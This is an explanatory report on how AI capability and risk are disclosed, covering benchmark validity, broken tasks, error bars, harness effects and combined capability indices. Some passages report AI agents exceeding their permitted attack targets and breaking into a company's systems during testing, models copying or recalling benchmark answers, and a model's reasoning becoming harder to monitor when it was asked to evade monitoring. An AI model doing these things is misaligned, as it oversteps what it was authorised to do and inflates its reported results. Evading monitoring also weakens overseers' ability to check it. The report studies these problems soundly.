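# Numbers and narrative in the disclosure of AI capability and risk

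## What are capability scores, risk scores and narrative disclosure?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence usually release a new model with the results of dozens of tests and a comparison with rival models. The largest developers usually add a judgement of how dangerous the model could be. Independent evaluators and campaign groups also publish scores. A capability score is a number that summarises how well a model did on a test or a set of tests. A risk score is a number, grade or level that expresses someone's judgement of how likely a model is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Narrative disclosure is the written account that accompanies a score. It explains what the testers tested and how, what they assumed, what the limits are and what they concluded. This report does not cover scores that AI systems assign to people, such as credit scores.

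### One model, several scores

OpenAI began to release its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains about forty test results, most of them percentages on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a science test. It scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, below the 65.0% scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

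Astra also has a score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two days before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also classified the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The level means roughly that the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A reader who wants to know whether to worry about Astra therefore has about forty test results, an index value and the label "Critical", with no obvious way to relate them.

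### Capability and risk

Both of OpenAI's criteria for the "Critical" level describe what a model can do, although the name suggests a measure of danger. The company applied them by combining benchmark results with the findings of experts who set the model to work on a hardened browser and operating system. The news site Axios also described the level as a capability, the potential to find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI gave its judgement about danger in a separate sentence of its statement, where it said it believes Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

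These two statements are compatible because capability is what a model can do in a test, while risk is the probability and severity of harm in the world. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take this definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards. They choose it over the looser definition in the general standard ISO 31000, which counts any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives as risk, including gains. They point out that under the safety definition, the results of capability tests "alone cannot express risk".

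Ziosi and colleagues give a simple example in which criminal groups of moderate means attack small firms with ransomware, using an AI model to collect email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 groups try to use the model this way in a year, half of them get past its safeguards, one in ten of those succeeds in extorting a firm, and each success costs the victim €200,000. The expected loss is 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × €200,000, or €1 million. If the developer then improves the safeguards so that only one group in fifty gets past them, the expected loss falls to €40,000. The risk has dropped by a factor of 25, but the model's ability to write malicious code and its benchmark score have not changed. A fuller estimate would also subtract the attacks that would have succeeded without any AI, which the benchmark doesn't measure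 either.

Capability still matters in this calculation, because a model that could not write working code would contribute almost nothing to this harm, whatever the criminals wanted. That is the best reason for developers to watch capability closely. Ziosi and colleagues report that leading companies currently rely on capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These thresholds describe abilities that trigger stated safeguards once a model reaches them. But a high capability score shows only that one factor in the product is large.

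Astra is an example. OpenAI ran the model without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. The version on sale refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% differs from the chance of misuse for two reasons. An attacker can try again, and if each try independently had an 8.5% chance of success, ten tries would produce at least one success about 59% of the time. The 91.5% also doesn't measure OpenAI's further defences behind the refusals, such as classifiers that monitor the system and teams that look for abuse after the fact.

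Capability scores can also understate what a model can do in practice because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, evaluators may give it less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will.

Some of the results in the Astra announcement measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave, which is neither capability nor risk. During a cyber test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model with a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Two days earlier, it had reported 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test it described in much the same way. Any estimate of risk should include this tendency, alongside capability, safeguards and the number of people with bad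 intentions. But OpenAI cautions that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions without cyber safeguards, and a model could behave differently in ordinary use.

### Quantitative, semi-quantitative and qualitative disclosure

Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk management standards allow an organisation to express risk in three forms. Capability can be expressed in the same three forms, and Astra's release contains an example of each.

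Quantitative disclosure gives measured or estimated quantities, such as counts, rates, probabilities or sums of money. Astra's 42.4% success rate on ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits, is quantitative. Semi-quantitative disclosure uses numbered or ordered categories that aren't based on measured probabilities or losses. The level "Critical" is semi-quantitative because it ranks above "High" but corresponds to no stated frequency of attacks or amount of damage. Qualitative disclosure uses only descriptive words, as when OpenAI writes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In OpenAI's two announcements, the precise figures all come from tests, and the conclusion about harm in the world is qualitative.

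The border between the last two forms is loose. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers are asked to estimate risk and can choose the format. The Code's examples, which Ziosi and colleagues reproduce, include a "qualitative" risk score with values such as "moderate" or "critical", and a quantitative grid that pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. None of the examples is labelled semi-quantitative. But it makes more sense to class the "qualitative" score that way, because its values are ordered and a reader can use them to rank one model above another, as with grades from one to five, which a free description does not allow.

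Narrative disclosure can accompany any of the three, and it often contains numbers itself. Its purpose is to explain how a score came about and what a reader can conclude from it. For example, OpenAI announced that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that a model has to work out for itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports both that score and a score of 62.7% for the same model. Both scores are genuine, but the tests used different harnesses (the software around a model during a test). Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that kept its internal reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. OpenAI discloses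 in a footnote that it used its own harness, which "changes two settings", but anyone who skips the footnote will misjudge how the 99.9% compares with other models' results.

Other parts of the written account have no headline score. OpenAI states in the body of its announcement that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, and that the company takes the decline seriously. This may be the most informative passage on the page for somebody concerned with risk, but the table of results has no row for it.

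### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Even a number that everyone trusts supports only some conclusions. In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by which conclusions they support, and three of his types cover most of the scores that AI developers publish.

On an ordinal scale, only order has meaning. Places in a race are ordinal because they show that the first runner beat the second, but not by how much. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences also have meaning. The step from 10° to 20° is as large as the step from 20° to 30°, but 20° is not twice as hot as 10°, because zero is just the point where water freezes. In Fahrenheit, 10°C and 20°C become 50° and 68°, and the second number is no longer double the first. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, so ratios also have meaning. A 20-kilogram sack weighs twice as much as a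 10-kilogram sack, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

Benchmark percentages are hard to assign to one of these types. A percentage is on a ratio scale as a count of tasks, but as a measure of the underlying ability it may do little more than rank the models. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reconstruct the logic of a program without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports 88.0% for Astra, 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra solved about seven times as many tasks as Claude Opus 5, but that doesn't make it seven times as good at reverse engineering. The benchmark's designers could have brought the two scores closer together by adding a hundred easy tasks, or driven them further apart by adding a hundred hard ones. Similarly, an index value of 166 is about 2.5% higher than 162, but this doesn't mean 2.5% more capability unless zero on the index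 means no capability.

Treating ordinal grades as quantities can lead to costly mistakes in assessing risk. Many organisations grade likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, then multiply the two grades. A risk with likelihood 2 and severity 4 scores 8, and so does a risk with likelihood 4 and severity 2. But ordinal grades only show order, which isn't enough to make their product meaningful. Suppose likelihood 2 means a 1% chance in a year and likelihood 4 means a 50% chance, while severity 2 means a loss of €100,000 and severity 4 means a loss of €100 million. The first risk then has an expected loss of €1 million a year and the second €50,000, a twenty-fold difference that the shared score doesn't show. Ziosi and colleagues grant that numerical scores make comparison and aggregation easier, but for this kind of reason they warn that a score can compress uncertainty and create a false sense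 of precision, especially when people use it to compare different kinds of harm or to allocate resources.

### What an agreed scale and a market price do

People rely on many numbers without reading an explanation because the unit is fixed, outsiders can make comparisons, and errors are penalised. A kilogram is the same in every shop, a doubtful customer can weigh the bag again at home, and an inspector can fine a shopkeeper whose scales are off. Market prices have similar properties and cover things that can't be weighed. The price of a company's bond, for example, reflects a judgement about the chance that the company will fail to pay. The price is in a known currency, any investor can compare it with the price of another bond, and a trader who misjudges the chance of default loses money. Markets do get prices wrong, sometimes for years, but someone who notices the error can profit from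 it.

All of this is largely missing for AI capability and risk. First, the unit of measurement changes. OpenAI's announcement cites version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, published by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, with scores of 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 and six points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm's page on the model, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, later showed a score of 57. Artificial Analysis keeps revising its index, which is sensible when models improve this fast, but this makes a score without a version number nearly useless.

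Outsiders can compare only part of what developers publish. ARC Prize's standard harness is an attempt to make results comparable, and several of the benchmarks in the Astra table are open to any developer, but others are not. Astra might have seen the older vulnerabilities in ExploitBench during training, so OpenAI built an internal version from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had come to light more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, compared with 100% on ExploitBench. This is one of the more revealing results in the release, but OpenAI's table gives figures for only two models, both its own. Risk has even fewer shared standards. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, a public authority sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers choose their own thresholds and apply them differently, some as a signal to stop and others as a trigger for stricter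 safeguards.

Penalties for error are weakest of all. A developer that underestimates a danger may eventually face lawsuits, regulators or departing customers, but no trader bets against its claim that a risk is sufficiently small. Errors in the claim are also slow to show. If a developer puts the chance of a disaster at 1% a year, a year without one is 99% likely if the estimate is right and still 95% likely if the true chance is 5%.

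## Does a benchmark score measure the ability it names?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Somebody choosing a model for a software company wants to know whether the model is good at software engineering. Inferring this from the score takes four steps, and a benchmark can fail at any of them.

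Benchmark designers begin by defining the ability they want to measure. Software engineering includes designing systems, reviewing colleagues' code and working out what customers need. SWE-bench covers one part of the job, resolving reported issues. Each task gives the model an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects and a copy of the code from before the fix. The model has to change the code to resolve the issue.

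The tasks should then represent the ability as the designers defined it. Twelve open-source projects may not resemble the private, half-documented code of an ordinary company. A model's training data may also have included the open-source code and the fixes.

Scoring has to separate success from failure. SWE-bench does this with two sets of automated tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. The model has no access to these tests and gets credit only if its change passes all of them. A good change can therefore score zero if the tests require something that the task description leaves out, and a bad change can get full credit if the tests check too little.

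The last step is to generalize from the benchmark to real work. An engineer at a company can ask what a vague request means, and somebody has to maintain the code for years. The benchmark covers neither, so a buyer has to either assume that success on isolated tasks predicts success on the job or find evidence that it does.

Psychologists have dealt with this kind of inference for decades, because they can't measure personality directly, as they can height. They call such a quantity a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) lists several aspects of construct validity that match the steps above. Content validity is whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, ecological validity is whether the test is relevant to real settings, and predictive validity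 is whether scores forecast later performance.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark designers attend to these steps. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

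Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Most (81.3%) scored answers at least partly by whether they exactly matched a reference answer. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) presented evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

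The reviewers also found that 27.0% of the benchmarks drew at least partly on whatever data was easy to get, which can distort a score. AIME, for example, is a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that a student can handle on paper. A model's score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues describe as a weakness of language models.

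They end with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else. A model that reasons well but formats its answer wrongly should not lose marks for reasoning.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range, for instance by random sampling.
4. When reusing an older dataset, report its limits and compare results on the old and new versions.
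5. Prepare for contamination, which means that test material has ended up in a model's training data. Designers can check for it and keep some tasks secret.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make, to see whether they come from a lack of the ability or from something else.
8. Give reasons for believing that the benchmark is valid for its purpose.

Bean and colleagues apply their own list to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. Its designers did well to write the problems from scratch, have people check them, and give their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not count as failures of reasoning. But models do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination, and nobody separated the difficulty of reading a problem from the difficulty of solving it. Bean and colleagues conclude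 that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics but much less clearly valid for "logical reasoning". Validity in this sense depends on the claim someone uses a score to make, so the same test can support a modest claim but not an ambitious one.

The review's percentages are less certain than their decimals suggest. Two reviewers independently judged only 46 of the articles, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which produce some of the most quoted results in launch announcements. More importantly, it records what designers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. Designers can also take great care and still produce a test with serious faults, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

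### Broken tasks and leaked answers

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had too many faulty tasks. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three assigned to each task, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500, the ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

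The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In a task from the project pylint, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a model can solve the problem correctly and still fail because it used another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests check for things that aren't in the task description. One task from the mathematics library sympy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a fix that dealt with three.

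These percentages refer to the 138 hard tasks and amount to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. If no model could solve any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so models were already close to that maximum. The audit may also have missed tasks whose tests let incomplete work pass, because such tasks look easy and the engineers examined only tasks that had looked hard.

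Models can exceed this ceiling if they already know the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of the official fixes or task descriptions word for word. GPT-5 could see the official fixes and could have given hints, so OpenAI used an additional model to check that it had not leaked too much. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

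OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months after making it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the company's audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while a separate team of engineers counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

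Meanwhile, scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, but a score of 80.3% means a model passed about 587. At least 56 of its passes must have come from broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers' count is right. Some of those passes are probably undeserved, because the engineers thought the main problem with 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass.

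Others may have come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, relays a study in which Cursor, which makes a programming tool, judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor blocked the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these second-hand figures are right, the model looked up the answers to about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points when it no longer could. Apparently it either could have solved most of those tasks without looking or remembered the answers from training, and the score doesn't show which.

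Even a mathematics benchmark, where each answer is either right or wrong, can be faulty, because people have to write the answer key. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, which take researchers hours or days, but on 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 and removed 7. A model could have answered one of the faulty problems correctly and received no credit.

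Secrecy protects against leaks better than vetting does. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. A public body may be better placed to hold the problems. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program of this kind at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which will test models on data their developers cannot see.

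### How much of a score is chance

Even if all 500 tasks in a benchmark are sound, secret and well chosen, a score of 80% still contains some luck, because another 500 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The score is an estimate of the success rate across that pool, which is what people want to know.

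The size of the likely error follows from a short calculation. Give each question 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not, and let p be the chance of success. The average result is p. The variance is the average squared distance from that average. With probability p the result lies 1 − p above it, and with probability 1 − p it lies p below it, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

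When questions are independent, their variances add up, so the number of correct answers out of n has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a proportion divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 500 questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. If testers drew many sets of 500 questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

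The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone, because both contain error. If two models each score about 80% on separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, and a gap of less than 5 points could easily be luck. Many announced gaps are smaller than that. The six-point rise in the SWE-bench Verified record is just above this threshold. According to *evalci* (2026), the paper accompanying a software library for such calculations, two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

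Testers can estimate the difference between two models more precisely when both answer the same questions, as they usually do. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so Miller recommends comparing results question by question. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference in the example falls from 2.5 points to 1.8. He illustrates the benefit with two invented models on three real tests. One model wins by 2.5 points on a set of 5,000 mathematics problems and loses by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two smaller tests. A reader who counts wins would choose the other model, but only the 2.5-point difference is statistically significant.

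All of this assumes that the questions are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about just 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong, so each extra question about the same passage adds less information than a question about a new one. In the extreme case, where 500 questions come in groups of five and a model always gets a whole group right or wrong, they give only as much information as 100 independent questions. The standard error at a score of 80% rises from 1.8 to 4 percentage points.

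Miller measured this effect on real results. On DROP the correct standard error was 1.34 points, 3.05 times what the simple formula gave, so the 9,622 questions had the precision of about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 projects, so they are hardly independent either, and the interval from 76.5% to 83.5% is probably too narrow.

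### Small tests and perfect scores

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this interval is unreliable on small tests. They simulated 80,000 results on tests of 3 to 100 questions, with the true success rate known. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Small tests matter more now because benchmarks for the most advanced models often have only tens or hundreds of questions, since hard questions from experts are expensive.

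The failure is most obvious near 0% and 100%. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 corresponds to 40 correct answers on the 41 problems in that tier that Epoch AI keeps private. The simple formula gives an interval from about 93% to 102%, but a score can't exceed 100%. At 41 out of 41 the standard error would be zero, which would imply certainty that the model solves every such problem. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that stays between 0% and 100%. For 40 out of 41, the Wilson interval runs from about 87% to just under 100%.

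Testers of dangerous behaviour often hope for a result of zero, which should also be reported with a confidence interval. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives the largest p that a tester cannot rule out at the 95% level. When n is larger than about 30, this p is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred runs without misbehaviour therefore rule out a rate above about 3%, and a thousand rule out a rate above about 0.3%. OpenAI's statement that Astra never went beyond its permitted target would be much stronger evidence after 10,000 runs than after 100. Runs that repeat the same few situations provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs, as with the questions about one passage in DROP.

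### NIST on the meaning of accuracy

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a February 2026 NIST report on the statistics of AI tests, separates two quantities that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance across the larger set of similar questions. Estimates of benchmark accuracy are uncertain only because the model answers inconsistently, and testers can reduce that uncertainty by asking each question several times. Estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which questions happened to be in the test, so their uncertainty intervals are wider. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when the evidence that one is better at that kind of question is weak.

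Asking the same questions again can't close this gap. Miller considers a case where question difficulty is spread evenly from trivial to impossible. Asking each question four times halves the variance of the score, but no amount of repetition removes more than two-thirds of it. The rest comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions would reduce it.

Saying that a model "is good at" something is a claim about its generalized accuracy. Confidence intervals for such claims treat the questions as a random sample, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used any random sampling. For the others, the margin of error applies to a hypothetical pool of questions similar to those the designers picked, not to the ability itself.

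NIST also tries a generalized linear mixed model on the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. This method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It requires more assumptions than a simple average, but when they hold, it gives narrower intervals and reveals patterns that an average hides. For example, the models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. They tended to get the same question about a small table of data right or wrong every time, but they were less consistent between attempts when judging whether an argument was logically valid. A user who gets a wrong answer and asks again is therefore more likely to get a right one on the logic tasks.

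### Two harnesses, two results

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ because of the harness. Sampling error explains almost none of the 37-point gap, so testing on more games would only have measured the gap more precisely.

Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, which determine how much it works through a problem before it acts. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the harness that preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

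ARC Prize explains that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, so 62.7% is the score to compare with rivals' results from that harness. The other harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The 99.9% score is more informative for customers who will use Astra with those features, and for people worried about misuse, since an attacker has no reason to choose the weaker setup.

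People mixed the two up almost at once. Astra's 99.9% spread widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement. But in July, before Astra launched, OpenAI had already shown that much of the older model's weakness came from the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

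We can't tell from either figure what the games measure. ARC Prize intends them to test how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar surroundings. With the developer's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

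The harness is one part of elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Another part is the number of attempts. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the original version of FrontierMath's easier tiers 32 times. The model solved 29% of the problems on average in a single attempt, and it solved 46% at least once across the 32 attempts. A mathematician who has to rely on the first answer can expect a success rate of roughly 29%, while the 46% matters to someone who can easily check answers, as a hacker often can by trying the attack.

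A score also depends on the time and tools a model is given. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI lets a model run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each and cuts it off after a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Testers can rarely be sure they have found the best setup, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability.

### Do flawed benchmarks still rank models correctly?

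A benchmark can give inaccurate scores and still rank models correctly. Every model fails an impossible task, so such tasks give no model an advantage. If 16.4% of tasks are impossible, a model that solves 80% of the sound tasks will score about 67%, and one that solves 75% will score about 63%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks higher.

The correction of FrontierMath tests this argument. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing firm's account of Epoch AI's release, reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking stayed broadly the same. This suggests that a benchmark's ranking can be fairly robust even when 42% of its problems contain errors. The Cursor study that Hyrax relays supports the same conclusion, because Cursor's own model lost about as much as Claude Opus 4.8 when neither could look up answers. Developers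 also show little sign of inflating their results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that most developers' reported scores closely matched its own independent runs. Others can therefore reproduce the scores, but a flawed test can give the same wrong result every time.

The argument works only if the flaws affect all models about equally, and contamination often affects some models more than others. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, 82 of them impossible without inside knowledge. A model that has not memorized any answers and solves 90% of the sound tasks scores about 75%. A weaker model solves 85% of the sound tasks but has memorized the answers to 31 of the impossible ones, the same number of impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved on SWE-bench Verified. It scores about 77% and ranks first. Those 31 tasks add 6.2 points to its score, slightly more than the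 record rose over the preceding six months.

Rankings are also least reliable among the best models, where people care about them most. When several models have solved nearly all the sound tasks, the remaining differences come mainly from faulty tasks, memorization and chance. A benchmark with 30% broken tasks may still separate a strong model from a weak one, but it helps little in choosing between models that score 79% and 81%. Different harnesses can change the order even among lower-ranked models, as the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% suggests.

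Someone deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards wants to know whether it can do a certain dangerous thing, and even a correct ranking of models doesn't show that. Tests that reject correct solutions are particularly bad for this purpose because they make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that faulty evaluations can distort its safety case for a model, since test results inform its deployment decisions.

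Even a correct and stable ranking of models doesn't show which ability the benchmark measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes investigating this through the pattern of scores across many benchmarks. If several tests all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on these tests should also correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. If mathematics scores predict programming scores as well as they predict each other, the mathematics tests probably measure some general ability, or the amount of computing power behind each model, and little that is specific to mathematics.

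## Can different tests be put on one common scale?

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which suggests that many results could be combined into a single number. Such a number would help with two problems. A benchmark can't measure further progress once the best models score close to 100% on it. And developers choose different benchmarks for their announcements, so two models often have few tests in common.

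Three organisations publish such a scale. Epoch AI infers its scale statistically from the pattern of scores, and Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses hours of human working time as its unit.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The method behind the index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the study and employs two of its five authors. Epoch AI says the index itself is independent.

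The method gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, while a model far above it should score nearly 100% and one far below it nearly 0%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is steepest when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard.

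Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 1, and we set the difficulty of X at 0. Model A has taken only X and scored 73%. The curve gives 73% when a model's capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, so A has a capability of 1. Model B has taken both benchmarks. It scored 88% on X, which gives it a capability of 2, and 50% on Y, so Y has a difficulty of 2. Model C has taken only Y and scored 73%, so its capability is 3. A and C have no test in common, but we can still place C two units above A. We can also predict how they would do on the tests they haven't taken. C should score about 95% on X, and A should score about 27% on Y.

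Real scores never fit the curve exactly, so Ho and colleagues choose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a value.

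### Which comparisons the index supports

In the example, the difficulty of X was zero only because we chose that value. We could multiply every capability and difficulty by 10, add 100 and divide the slopes by 10. Models A, B and C would then have capabilities of 110, 120 and 130, and X would have a difficulty of 100. The predicted score of C on X would be σ(0.1 × (130 − 100)) = σ(3), or 95%, as before. All the other predictions would stay the same, so we could not use test results to decide which version of the scale is right.

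The scale's zero and unit are therefore conventions. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1, which gives GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

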